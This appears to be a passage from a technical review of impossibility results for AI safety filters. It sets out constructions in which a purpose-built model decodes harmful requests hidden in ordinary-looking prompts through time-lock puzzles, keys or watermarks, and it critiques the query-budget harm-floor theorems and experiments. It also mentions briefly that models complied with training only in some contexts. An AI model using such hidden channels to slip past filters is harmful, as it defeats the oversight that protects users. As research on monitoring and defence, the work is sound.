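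Shortening n loses information, so several candidates fit the hash, and M′ has to try them all, using t squarings for each. To make R ten times closer to random, G′ must leave M′ about a hundred times as many candidates. Parts of the solution s might be predictable, so instead of using s directly as an encryption key, G′ uses a method of Goldreich and Levin to extract a few bits from it that look random to anyone who can't compute s. G′ then combines these bits with m to get a ciphertext that also looks random.

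M′ treats every prompt as if it might contain a puzzle. If one of the candidates decrypts to an entry on its list of harmful prompts, M′ answers that entry. Otherwise, it answers the visible text. An innocent prompt will occasionally decrypt to a listed entry by accident. If hidden messages have 40 bits, the list has a million entries and M′ tries 100 candidates per prompt, this happens about once in 10,000 prompts.

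The proof allows only hidden messages with a length of order log λ, where λ is the key length, so a message works more like an index into a list that M′ already has than like free text. The theorem keeps the filter's advantage below some fixed power of 1/λ, which is not negligible in the strict sense, because pushing it lower would leave M′ with too many candidates.

### How a good filter would break the puzzle

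Suppose someone had a fast filter that blocked prompts from G′ noticeably more often than prompts from G. They could use it to test whether a given string was a disguised puzzle or a series of coin tosses. They would give the sampler the string in place of its random bits, run the filter on the resulting prompt, and guess that the string was a disguised puzzle if the filter blocked the prompt. Coin tosses produce a prompt like those from G, and a disguised puzzle produces one like those from G′, so the test distinguishes the two kinds of string about as well as the filter distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The test takes hardly any longer than the filter, since the only extra work is generating one prompt.

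Goldreich and Levin showed how to turn such a test into a procedure that computes the solution. That procedure would solve the puzzle in far fewer than t steps, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can, so no such filter exists.

Marinov and Fitzgerald's proof compares three distributions in sequence: the prompts of G′, the prompts the sampler writes when it gets truly random bits, and the prompts of G. The puzzle and the hash limit how well a fast filter can tell the first two apart. The last two differ only by rounding, so even a filter with unlimited time could barely tell them apart. The filter's advantage in telling the prompts of G′ from those of G is at most the sum of its advantages on these two pairs.

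The argument uses only the filter's running time and its decisions, so it doesn't depend on how the filter works or what data its developers trained it on.

### The harm that remains

Let A be the distribution of prompts that G′ writes for a fixed harmful prompt m, and let p be the probability that M′ would answer one of them harmfully if there were no filter. Write α for the filter's false refusal rate on G, and ν for its advantage in telling A from G. (The α in the discussion of hard-core sets was something else.) As before, the filter can block at most a share α + ν of the attacker's prompts. Even if every prompt it blocks would have led to harm,

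R(F, A) = Pr[harmful] − Pr[harmful and blocked] ≥ p − Pr[blocked] ≥ p − α − ν.

The earlier formula η(1 − φ − δ) requires each of the attacker's prompts to draw a harmful answer with probability at least η, while p − α − ν needs only the average of these probabilities. In the earlier example, both give a floor of about 0.79.

Definitions of advantage vary, which can lead to mistakes. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a paper on attacks against classifiers, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) define it as the probability of guessing correctly minus one half. This is half the advantage as defined here, which is the difference in acceptance rates, so with their definition the bound becomes p − α − 2ν.

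By the first part of the theorem, p is roughly the probability that M would answer m harmfully if asked openly with no filter. So the filter reduces harm by at most α + ν, and an operator who wants a larger reduction has to refuse more of G's harmless prompts. The bound is uninformative if M has learned to refuse m, because p is then close to zero. Ball and colleagues assume an unsafe model, and their theorem is about whether a filter can make up for that.

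### A model built for the purpose

M′ searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and acts on what it finds. No honest developer would build such a model, and Ball and colleagues concede that it may seem contrived. They reply mainly that a regulator or an outside firm may have to supply a filter without access to the model's internals. That filter would have to work for every model, and M′ is a counterexample showing that no filter does.

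This reply is correct, but it means the proof rules out only a guarantee that covers all models. A company that trained its own model, and has good reason to think the model contains no puzzle solver, doesn't need that guarantee.

The July version also cites a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from smart contracts on Ethereum (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), in which the thieves exploited a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. But one example doesn't show how often contrived weaknesses become real ones. Both versions cite 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which language models complied with their training objectives in some contexts and not in others. These experiments are evidence that a model can have a hidden mode, but a mode that depends on context is very different from one that solves number-theoretic puzzles. Ball and colleagues also say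 that the match is inexact.

In their own, more relevant experiment, two fairly small guard models let through many known jailbreak prompts, and usually more when the prompts took extra work to interpret. A model may need only general ability, and no special routine, to understand a prompt that its filter can't.

The theorem is more worrying for someone who buys a model from a developer they don't trust. As with a planted backdoor, the buyer would probably find nothing wrong when testing the model on ordinary prompts. The buyer could look for a slowdown, though, because M′ must attempt the puzzle on every prompt, which makes it slower than M by a factor that grows with the key length.

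### How much weaker the filter has to be

The theorem compares t with t^ε, which can be an enormous gap. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million. A filter with 1% of the model's computing time would have ten billion steps and fall well outside it. (Even these figures are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as the key length grows and doesn't fix the constants.)

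The theorem leaves open what filters with running times between t^ε and t can do, so it doesn't prove Ball and colleagues' conclusion that the resources spent on safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". This gap might be smaller than the formal statement suggests, since cryptographers conjecture that solving the puzzle takes time proportional to t, which would allow an ε close to 1. But the proof loses some of this hardness, and nobody has worked out how much.

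A model's advantage over its filter on a time-lock puzzle also depends more on how many steps it can run in sequence than on how much arithmetic it does. A model with a hundred times as many parameters as its filter does far more arithmetic per token, but much of it happens in parallel. If the model has only twice as many layers, its advantage is closer to a factor of two. It can gain more by reasoning at length before it answers, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

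Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons for assuming that the filter has less computing time than the model. If the filter were as capable as the model, the operator could use it in place of the model. It would also be just as hard to align. Some other kind of prompt might still fool it, although the theorem doesn't establish this last point.

Computing time and intelligence are different things, but the first two reasons treat them as the same. Squaring numbers, for example, takes computing time but no intelligence. A short program that spent t steps per candidate on every prompt would catch everything G′ sends, yet it would be useless as a chatbot and its values would not be a concern. The operator would still need at least as much computing time for filtering as for answering.

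Głuch and colleagues give a more favourable rule for classifiers. If the attacker has a computing budget of T, a defender with a budget of about T² can build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions, but sometimes none exists. They prove that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark that the owner of a trained classifier can hide in it, a defence, or a "transferable attack", which consists of inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every defender with the given resources. They use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to construct a task with such an attack.

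Głuch and colleagues also show that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic primitive, a basic building block of cryptographic systems, so these attacks require some cryptographic hardness in the task. Tasks of bounded VC dimension, which are simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples, always have a defence, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It is an open question whether the harmfulness of prompts is that simple, and the theorems cover classification rather than text generation.

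### What access to the model would change

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and recommend that auditors get to see the weights. For the time-lock theorem, whether this access helps depends on how auditors use it. The proof doesn't rely on the weights being hidden from the filter. The generator G, the list of harmful prompts and the number of steps can all be public, so a fast filter would fail even if it had a full copy of M′.

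An auditor with the weights can instead inspect the model before deployment, find the puzzle solver and remove it. The auditor can spend weeks on this, whereas a filter has a fraction of a second. Finding and removing the solver may still be hard in a real neural network, where it wouldn't appear as labelled lines of code, and work on undetectable backdoors suggests that this could sometimes be impossible.

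A probe would help more directly. M′ solves the puzzle to answer, so the decrypted m appears somewhere in its activations, and a probe at the right place could read it without solving the puzzle.

### Prompts with enough randomness in them

G's prompts also have to be unpredictable enough to hold R. With a 2,048-bit n, R comes to more than 10,000 bits, including the hashed n, the random number r, the description of the hash function and a few smaller parts. If each character of a prompt carried about one bit of unpredictability, the prompt would need over 10,000 characters, or several pages. An operator who accepted only short questions would be safe from this construction, but one whose users paste in whole documents would not be.

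Ball and colleagues argue that suitable generators are easy to find, because popular chatbots have millions of users and G has to imitate only some of them. That is enough for the theorem, but if G imitates a small group, the operator can refuse that whole group while barely raising the overall false refusal rate. The bound p − α − ν matters in practice only if the operator is committed to serving the people G imitates.

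The condition as stated is also slightly too weak. It requires high entropy, which measures unpredictability on average. Suppose half of G's prompts are "hello" and the other half are long and varied. The average is high, but the sampler writes "hello" half the time, and then the puzzle is lost and M′ has nothing to decrypt, which roughly halves p. For the proof to work, almost every prompt must be unpredictable enough, a stronger but natural requirement.

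### Keys instead of time locks

If the attacker and the model can share a key, the attacker doesn't need a time lock. The July version gives two theorems of this kind in its main text. In both, G′ encrypts the harmful prompt into a ciphertext that looks random and, as before, uses the ciphertext to write an ordinary prompt. M′ recovers the ciphertext from the prompt and decrypts it with its key.

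| What the attacker uses | What the proof assumes | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A time-lock puzzle | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Those much faster than the model |
| A public key that M′ publishes | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| A secret key shared with M′ | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| A secret key used for a single prompt | Nothing | All, even with unlimited time |

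A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography requires at least that such functions exist. The last row needs no assumption because a random key as long as the message and used only once makes the ciphertext perfectly random. The prompt then has the same distribution as G's, apart from rounding, so a filter has nothing to detect.

With keys, the filter can be far more powerful than the model and still fail. The filter's advantage is also negligible in the full sense, and the hidden prompt can be long. But Ball and colleagues treat the time-lock theorem as their main result, because it needs no collusion between the model and the attacker. This clearly improves on the secret-key version, in which only people with the key can attack. The improvement over the public-key version is less obvious, because any user can attack there too, and a developer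 who builds in a puzzle solver seems hardly more innocent than one who publishes a key.

Access to the weights matters more here, because M′ must store its decryption key somewhere, and a filter that had the key could decrypt the hidden prompt as quickly as M′ does.

### Filters that read the answer

An output filter that reads both the prompt and the answer has more information than one that reads only the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that it can still fail, in this case even if it runs for longer than the model.

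Like G′ before it, M′ now writes an ordinary-looking answer whose random choices conceal a puzzle with a harmful message locked inside. M′ only has to make the puzzle, which is quick for anyone who knows the primes, so the puzzle can be much harder than anything M′ could solve. The theorem then covers filters with a running time of up to 2^(ελ), which is exponential in the key length and far more than M′ uses.

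This requires a harm predicate that solves the puzzle and classifies the answer as harmful based on the solution. Ball and colleagues therefore choose the definition of harm along with the model. They interpret this definition as whether the answer turns out to be harmful in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. They concede that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem is about harm that nobody can quickly see in the text, and their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

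The example is more persuasive than the formal construction, in which unlocking the message takes about 2^λ steps. No user could do this, so the message would never hurt anyone. Ball and colleagues note that M′ can use an easier puzzle, though the theorem then covers only filters whose running time is below t^ε for the smaller t. That version describes a more realistic danger, in which a determined user spends days unlocking an answer that the filter had to judge in a second. The danger then depends on how much more computing time the user has than the filter, not on how powerful the model is.

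### Filters that rewrite the prompt

The filters so far either pass or block a text. A filter that rewords every prompt before passing it on would defeat the time-lock attack without having to detect it. M′ recovers R from the exact text, so even a small change near the beginning would scramble the puzzle and leave M′ with only the visible question to answer. However, honest users would get an answer to a slightly different question than the one they typed.

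A defender can detect an adversarial input or mitigate it by giving a correct answer anyway. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that the two are equivalent for classifiers but not always for models that generate text or other content. A classification task has one right answer for each input, so a defender who can restore that answer can also detect an attack by checking whether the model's original answer differs from it. A generative task has many acceptable answers, so a different answer doesn't prove an attack. The paper constructs generative tasks in which mitigation is possible but detection provably isn't.

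In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) study how to remove a backdoor from a classifier without first detecting it.

Ball and colleagues therefore needed a separate theorem for filters that rewrite prompts. It uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that a generator leaves in its text and that a secret key can reveal. Suppose a watermark survives every edit in some class E, can't be detected without the key, and practically never appears in unmarked text. G′ then writes watermarked versions of G's prompts, and M′ gives a harmful answer whenever it finds the mark. A filter restricted to edits in E can't remove the mark, and can't block the marked prompts without also blocking G's.

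The informal statement of this theorem omits the shared key that the formal version requires. The attacker also gains less, because the mark is either present or absent, so it can trigger harmful behaviour but can't carry a request of the attacker's choice.

The result covers only filters whose edits the watermark survives. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that no known watermark survives all edits, and an editor who may delete the whole text can always remove the watermark. If E contains only small changes, such as swapping a few words, the theorem doesn't cover a filter that paraphrases the whole prompt. An operator can rewrite a prompt only so far before the model answers a question the user didn't ask.

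## Whether a limited query budget leaves a minimum of harm

Operators can limit both how long a filter runs and how often it queries the model. The time-lock theorem of Ball and colleagues concerns running time. Dutt and colleagues instead limit a filter to q model queries per prompt. They claim that every such filter leaves a minimum of harm, and support this with an experiment and several theorems, which they prove only in outline.

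Their filters choose which of the model's candidate answers to release, and the prompts come from a fixed set, so nobody adapts them to the filter. The results therefore apply only partly to input filters. An input filter could also make trial queries, having the model answer a prompt a few times before deciding whether to let it through, and it would have the same trouble judging the answers. But an input filter can block the prompt, and much of the argument depends on whether a filter is allowed to block prompts.

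### What training leaves in place

The argument starts with a base model, which has only learnt to continue text, and which developers then train to refuse harmful requests. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and P′(y | x) the same probability after training. The training is support-preserving if

P(y | x) > 0 implies P′(y | x) > 0,

which means that it makes no possible answer impossible.

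By Theorem 1, if the base model can answer x harmfully, then so can the trained model. For text, this follows because any harmful answer with positive probability under the base model P also has positive probability under the trained model P′.

The assumption is realistic. Language models compute the probabilities of the next token with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability. (Operators who cut off the unlikeliest tokens during sampling do remove some answers.)

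A positive probability can still be tiny. In exponential reweighting, a form of training that Dutt and colleagues consider, each answer's probability is proportional to its old value times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the training. If harmful answers get one point less reward than harmless ones and β is 20, the odds of a harmful answer fall by a factor of nearly 500 million. A model that used to answer harmfully one time in ten would then do so about twice in ten billion.

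Wu and colleagues observed something similar for correct answers when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other problems, usually with a thousand or more attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. The trained model could still, in principle, have answered those 175 correctly. Theorem 1 is correct, but it doesn't limit how rare harmful answers can become.

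### A filter that always refuses

According to the main proposition, if training preserves the support and some of the prompts can lead to a harmful answer, then for each query budget q there is a constant c_q > 0 such that every filter with that budget has residual harm of at least c_q.

A limited query budget does not by itself guarantee that some harm remains. A filter that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt makes no queries, so it stays within any budget, and its residual harm is zero. Adding the premise that a filter must release one of the answers it has sampled rules this filter out. Dutt and colleagues probably assume this premise, since the filters in their main experiment must always select an output.

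With that premise the proposition is true, and the proof doesn't need any of the theorems. Let p_x be the probability that the model answers prompt x harmfully, and give the filter a perfect scorer, which always recognises harm. The filter then releases a harmful answer only if all q samples are harmful, which happens with probability p_x^q. No other filter can do better, because when every sample is harmful, so is whatever it releases. Therefore

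R(F, D) ≥ E[p_x^q],

where E is the average over prompts drawn from D.

How fast this floor falls as the budget grows depends on how p_x varies between prompts. In all three rows of the following table, the model answers harmfully half of the time on average:

| Chance of a harmful answer (p_x) | q = 1 | q = 4 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every prompt | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
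| Spread evenly between 0 and 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 100% for half the prompts, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As q grows, E[p_x^q] tends to the share of prompts with p_x = 1, so the bottom row is the only case where harm stays above a fixed positive level however large the budget. Support preservation, the assumption that keeps harmful answers possible, also rules out this case. The base model gives every prompt some chance of a refusal, so the trained model does too, and p_x is below 1 everywhere. With a perfect scorer, the minimum harm is therefore positive for each fixed budget but shrinks to zero as the budget grows.

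Residual harm can shrink very slowly as the query budget q grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) studies models that make repeated attempts at a set of problems. For each problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially, but a few very hard problems can make the average across problems fall much more slowly. Residual harm is the same kind of average, taken over prompts, where an attempt succeeds if the answer is harmless, which has probability s = 1 − p_x. If the density of prompts near s = 0 is proportional to s^(b−1), the average falls in proportion to q^(−b). With b = 0.1, quadrupling the budget reduces residual harm by only 13%, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

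The assumption that the filter must release one of its samples matters even more when an attacker chooses the prompts. If an attacker finds a prompt with p_x = 0.99, a filter with a perfect scorer and 64 samples releases a harmful answer 53% of the time. If the same filter may refuse when all of its samples are harmful, residual harm is zero at any budget, and E[p_x^q] is the share of prompts it refuses.

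### An input filter with trial answers

Now suppose that an input filter has the model write q trial answers, and blocks the prompt if any of them is harmful. Otherwise the model writes a fresh answer for the user. With a perfect scorer, residual harm is

R(F, D) = E[p_x(1 − p_x)^q].

The expression p(1 − p)^q is largest at p = 1/(q + 1). For q = 64 its maximum is just under 0.6%, so residual harm stays below 0.6% for every distribution of prompts, including an attacker's. The filter must generate 64 extra answers per prompt, and it blocks a prompt with p_x = 1% nearly half of the time. An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Still, the filter's bound is far lower than under forced release, which would allow residual harm close to 1.

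Trial answers provide information that the prompt alone may not. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, of which 1,535 were harmful. Labels on the prompts agreed only weakly with labels on the whole exchange, mostly because models gave safe answers to malicious prompts. Whether a prompt led to harm also depended on the model.

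### Harm that the filter cannot recognise

Theorem 2 drops the perfect scorer and uses a pseudorandom function f_k, which anyone with the secret key k can compute quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish f_k from a function whose values come from independent coin tosses, even if it can query the function at inputs of its choice. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist.

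In the construction, an answer contains a bit b and two strings, c and r. It is harmful if b equals f_k(x, c) and r passes a separate check. The filter doesn't have k, so once r passes the check, whether the answer is harmful looks to it like a coin toss. This is like the earlier example of a group of prompts with a hidden bit, except that the bit is now in the answer.

The theorem compares the filter with an "ideal eliminator", which deletes every harmful answer and scales up the rest:

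P*(y | x) is proportional to P(y | x) if h(x, y) = 0, and is zero if h(x, y) = 1.

According to Theorem 2, if one-way functions exist, there is a family of models for which no efficient black-box filter comes close to P*. The average total variation distance between the filter's output and P* exceeds some constant for infinitely many key lengths.

This is a bound on distance, and it doesn't imply one on harm. P* never gives a harmful answer, so a filter's residual harm can't exceed its distance from P*. But it can be much lower. For example, suppose that r passes the check in 80% of the model's answers, and half of those are harmful. The remaining 20% are all harmless. A filter that can compute the check but lacks the key can then choose how often to release an answer that passes it:

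| Share of released answers that pass the check | Residual harm | Distance from the ideal eliminator |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as the model writes them | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0.67 |

No efficient filter without the key can get noticeably closer to the ideal than 0.33, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 holds in this example. Yet the filter in the bottom row is harmless even though it is the furthest from the ideal.

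The bottom row contradicts a step in the proof outline, which is that no efficient filter can reduce harm below the model's original level. Dutt and colleagues don't state that the check is hidden from the filter. Their step would be correct if every answer the filter could release, including a refusal, had the same hidden chance of being harmful, but real refusals don't share that chance. The theorem can probably be repaired, because a filter close to P* would have to release many answers that pass the check and have the harmless value of b, and it can't find those without the key.

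The ideal eliminator is also a strange target, because its definition uses the base model instead of the trained one. If training makes harmless answers shorter or more polite, the distance from P* grows, even when the filter removes all the harm and nothing else.

### Counting statistical queries

Theorem 3 concerns filters that learn about harm only through averages. Reyzin (2020) explains this model in a survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. An algorithm queries the average of some function of an example and its label, and receives a reply accurate to within a tolerance τ, without ever seeing individual examples. A query for the share of answers that both mention a password and are harmful might reveal only that the share is between 9% and 11%.

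According to the theorem, there is a class of harm labels with VC dimension d for which any filter limited to m statistical queries has residual harm of at least order d/m on some distribution. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A filter that always refuses would also contradict the theorem, but the theorem has other problems.

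The proof outline uses an error of order m/d, the inverse of the claimed rate. For d = 100 and m = 1,000, d/m is 0.1 and m/d is 10, which can't be a probability. An error of order m/d would also rise as the filter makes more queries. The rate in the theorem makes more sense, but the outline doesn't derive it.

The theorem also leaves out the tolerance, and without it the number of queries means little. For example, if there are d equally likely inputs, each labeled +1 or −1, a query can return the average of the i-th label times 2^(−i). Each combination of labels gives a different average, so one sufficiently accurate reply reveals all d labels.

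Even with a stated tolerance, a floor of d/m conflicts with a known result. Reyzin reports a theorem of Aslam and Decatur that an algorithm can reach any error ε with a number of queries that grows only as log²(1/ε), provided the tolerance shrinks in proportion to ε. If the floor were d/m, a filter would need a thousand times as many queries to reduce the error from one in a million to one in a billion, but Aslam and Decatur's bound rises by a factor of only 2.25. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) restates the result with a different tolerance, and the number of queries again depends on log(1/ε).

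Achieving the smaller error requires replies that are a thousand times more accurate. Estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² samples, so each query needs about a million times as many samples. The standard lower bound of order d/m on the error applies to learning from m labelled examples, which aren't interchangeable with statistical queries.

The theorem also uses the wrong dimension. It uses the VC dimension, but the statistical-query dimension limits statistical queries. That dimension, which Dutt and colleagues refer to in their main text, is the largest number d of labelings in the class such that any two have a correlation of at most 1/d in absolute value. It is at least of the same order as the VC dimension and can be exponentially larger.

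A parity function labels a string by whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even. For 100-bit strings, parity functions have a VC dimension of 100 but a statistical-query dimension of 2¹⁰⁰. According to a 1994 theorem that Reyzin includes, an algorithm with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries to do even slightly better than guessing, where d is the statistical-query dimension. With τ = 0.001, that is about 6 × 10²³ queries. Some labels therefore cannot be predicted with any feasible number of statistical queries, which is a much stronger limit than d/m.

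But the limit applies only to algorithms that see just averages. With somewhat more than 100 labelled examples, anyone can find the secret positions by solving linear equations. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows that an efficient algorithm can learn some parity functions that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can, even when the labels contain random errors. Real filters read individual answers, including the "statistical-query filter" in Dutt and colleagues' experiment, so a corrected Theorem 3 wouldn't cover them.

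Theorem 4 combines the other three into a general harm floor, so it has the same gaps.

### Rates that fall and then flatten

The experiment used two sources of prompts. Dutt and colleagues wrote some themselves, asking for help with cybersecurity in innocent terms, and took others from the unsafe part of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. They set budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 queries per prompt and tested three main filters:

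- The black-box filter samples several answers and releases the one with the lowest risk score, which it computes from keywords.
- The "white-box-inspired" filter adds rough measures of length and confidence to the score.
- The statistical-query filter spends part of its budget on estimating typical scores, and then accepts an answer that scores below a threshold.

Another keyword rule decided whether the released answer counted as harmful. It looked for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions, and let a strong refusal override them. For the black-box filter, the share of harmful answers was as follows:

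| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The other two filters did slightly worse, and none of the three reached zero. A more elaborate filter, which also looked for exploit patterns and had the model criticise its own answers, didn't reach zero either. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rates level off at some minimum level of harm.

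But the rates fell by another 0.02 or 0.03 between 16 and 64 queries for all nine combinations of model and filter. The results for the 120B model are close to the curve 0.24/q^(1/4), which gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.085 at 1, 16 and 64 queries and tends to zero as the number of queries q grows. The LLaMA results, however, flatten more than a curve of this kind would.

The differences are also small compared with the likely noise. With q = 1, every filter has only one answer to release, so all three should have the same rate, but their rates differ by up to 0.03, as much as the decline from 16 to 64 queries. Dutt and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

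### Other explanations for the plateau

Forced release could explain much of the flattening. If the scorer were perfect and every prompt had the same p_x, 16 samples would have reduced LLaMA's rate from 0.42 to about one in a million. For a perfect scorer to leave a rate of 0.26 at 64 samples, at least 23% of the prompts must produce an answer labelled harmful more than 95% of the time. This is possible, since the prompts were meant to elicit such answers. A filter allowed to refuse could have blocked those answers.

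The scorer's errors can also set a minimum level of harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests. Some wrong programs also pass, and allowing more attempts doesn't make a program that passes more likely to be right. The same holds for a filter that samples until an answer passes. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and the scorer passes 5% of the harmful answers and 90% of the harmless ones. Then 3.6% of the answers that pass are harmful, however large the query budget is.

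The black-box filter ranks answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, which can be worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives the formula for releasing the lowest-scoring of K samples. An answer's chance of release is proportional to its original probability times the probability that the other K − 1 samples all score higher. As K grows, the released answer is more likely to be one with the very lowest scores, even if it is harmful. In an example where 10% of answers are harmful without keywords, 30% are harmful with keywords, and 5% are harmless without keywords, the rate of harm rises from 40% with one sample towards 67% with many.

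*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves that when a model rarely gives an acceptable answer to a prompt, drawing more samples raises the chance of releasing an unacceptable answer that the scorer rates as acceptable. In Dutt and colleagues' experiment, the rates fell overall, so this effect can't have dominated, but it may have slowed the decline.

Errors in the harm labels could also produce a floor. If the keyword rule always marks a harmless explanation of an attack as harmful, the measured p_x can be close to 1 when the true value is zero, and more sampling will not correct the error. Other keyword rules have made large errors. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes one that gives a clear refusal a harm score of 30 because the refusal contains words like "harmful" and "illegal", while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words would score 0. *A Blind Spot in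 Alignment* (2026) tested a list of refusal phrases on 200 answers from 32 models, and the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Dutt and colleagues used different lists, so their error rates may be higher or lower.

Better labels would help, but they wouldn't give an exact level of harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 ways of measuring harm, and the best existing one scored 0.823 out of 1 at ranking harmful answers above harmless ones. Language-model judges tended to overrate the harm in answers that agreed to a harmful request but contained nothing useful. Human annotators also disagree. In an audit of 1,050 exchanges for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one marked 161 as harmful and another marked 103.

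A follow-up experiment could distinguish these explanations by having people label all 64 candidates for each prompt, as well as the released one. If a harmless candidate was available and the filter released a harmful one, the scorer caused the error. If all 64 were harmful, the error came from requiring the filter to release an answer. If people judge the released answer harmless, the keyword label was wrong.

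The comparison between models is also weak evidence. Rates were lower for the larger models, but Dutt and colleagues describe these as also more heavily safety-tuned, so we can't attribute the difference to size alone. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* found no consistent relation between size and harm. Dutt and colleagues also ran a small test on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safety instruction and a keyword filter. They found some harm from every model but didn't vary the query budget, so the test can't show a plateau.

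Dutt and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including their use of heuristic labels instead of human judgments and their incomplete coverage of attack types. They describe the measured floors as evidence of risk in the settings they tested, not as definitive lower bounds for other systems. They also don't claim that alignment is impossible or that existing systems must be unsafe.

### Less harm, fewer useful answers

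A weaker claim survives all of these objections, and it holds even for filters that may refuse. It applies the earlier bound for indistinguishable prompts to answers. If the filter's advantage in telling harmful from harmless answers within some group is at most δ, and it passes a share s of the harmless ones, it must pass at least s − δ of the harmful ones. If the harmful answers in the group make up a share w of everything the model writes, and the filter checks one answer per prompt, then

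R(F, D) ≥ w(s − δ).

With w = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, an operator who wants residual harm of at most 0.4% can let through no more than 2% of the group's harmless answers. The filter can eliminate the harm entirely only by blocking nearly all of the harmless answers that look like the harmful ones.

A larger query budget doesn't improve this trade-off within the group, because further samples add both harmful and harmless answers. But a larger budget can help the filter find a different answer that it recognises as harmless, so the user gets that answer instead of a refusal. An input filter can't make that substitution, so when it blocks a prompt, the user also loses any answers that would have been easy to recognise as safe.

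## Guarantees that can be proved, and their conditions

A filter that has to judge every prompt will misjudge some, and an attacker can send those repeatedly. If the filter may decline to judge, it can refuse prompts that its training gives it no basis for judging. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is enough to limit both errors and refusals, even against an attacker who knows the filter and has unlimited computing power. But the proof requires correct labels, a known class of possible rules, and access to the attacker's prompts before any of them is answered. Other guarantees assume much less, but cover only prompts made by adding a few words to one the filter already catches.

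### Filters that may decline

In the PQ learning model, training prompts come from a distribution P, and each has a correct label f(x), harmful or harmless. The prompts the filter receives in use come from a distribution Q, which an attacker may choose. The learner gets n labelled prompts from P and n unlabelled prompts from Q, then produces a classifier h and a set S of prompts on which to use it. Outside S the learner declines to classify, which for an input filter means blocking the prompt.

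Two rates matter:

err_Q = Pr[x drawn from Q lies in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)]

rej_P = Pr[x drawn from P lies outside S]

For a PQ learner, let rej_P be the share of past prompts, drawn from P, that it rejects, and err_Q the share of future prompts, drawn from Q, that it accepts and misclassifies. If the sample size n is large enough, rej_P + err_Q stays below any chosen ε > 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P and Q. Residual harm R(F, Q) is at most err_Q, because accepting a harmful prompt is one kind of error. The guarantee holds even if Q does not resemble P, whereas conformal methods set a threshold from past prompts and usually need future prompts to resemble them.

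Declining everything or declining nothing makes one of the rates zero. Keeping the two rates low together requires both the option to decline and the unlabelled prompts from Q, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*.

For example, suppose each prompt has a score from 0 to 100, and a prompt is harmful if its score falls in some unknown interval. If training prompts at 40 and 60 are harmful and their nearest harmless neighbours are at 30 and 75, the filter can avoid all errors by declining between 30 and 40 and between 60 and 75. If no training prompt is harmful, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training prompts, and declining in all the gaps would mean declining almost everything. A filter that has access to the test prompts needs to decline only in gaps that contain more than, say, ten of them. If it labels everything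 else harmless, it makes at most ten errors on those test prompts, because the interval fits into a single gap.

### The Rejectron algorithm

The learner must be given a class C of rules that contains f, and the bounds depend on d, the VC dimension of C. For intervals, d = 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of k numbers with a threshold, d = k + 1.

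Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled prompts. Because C contains f, some rule in C fits all the labels.
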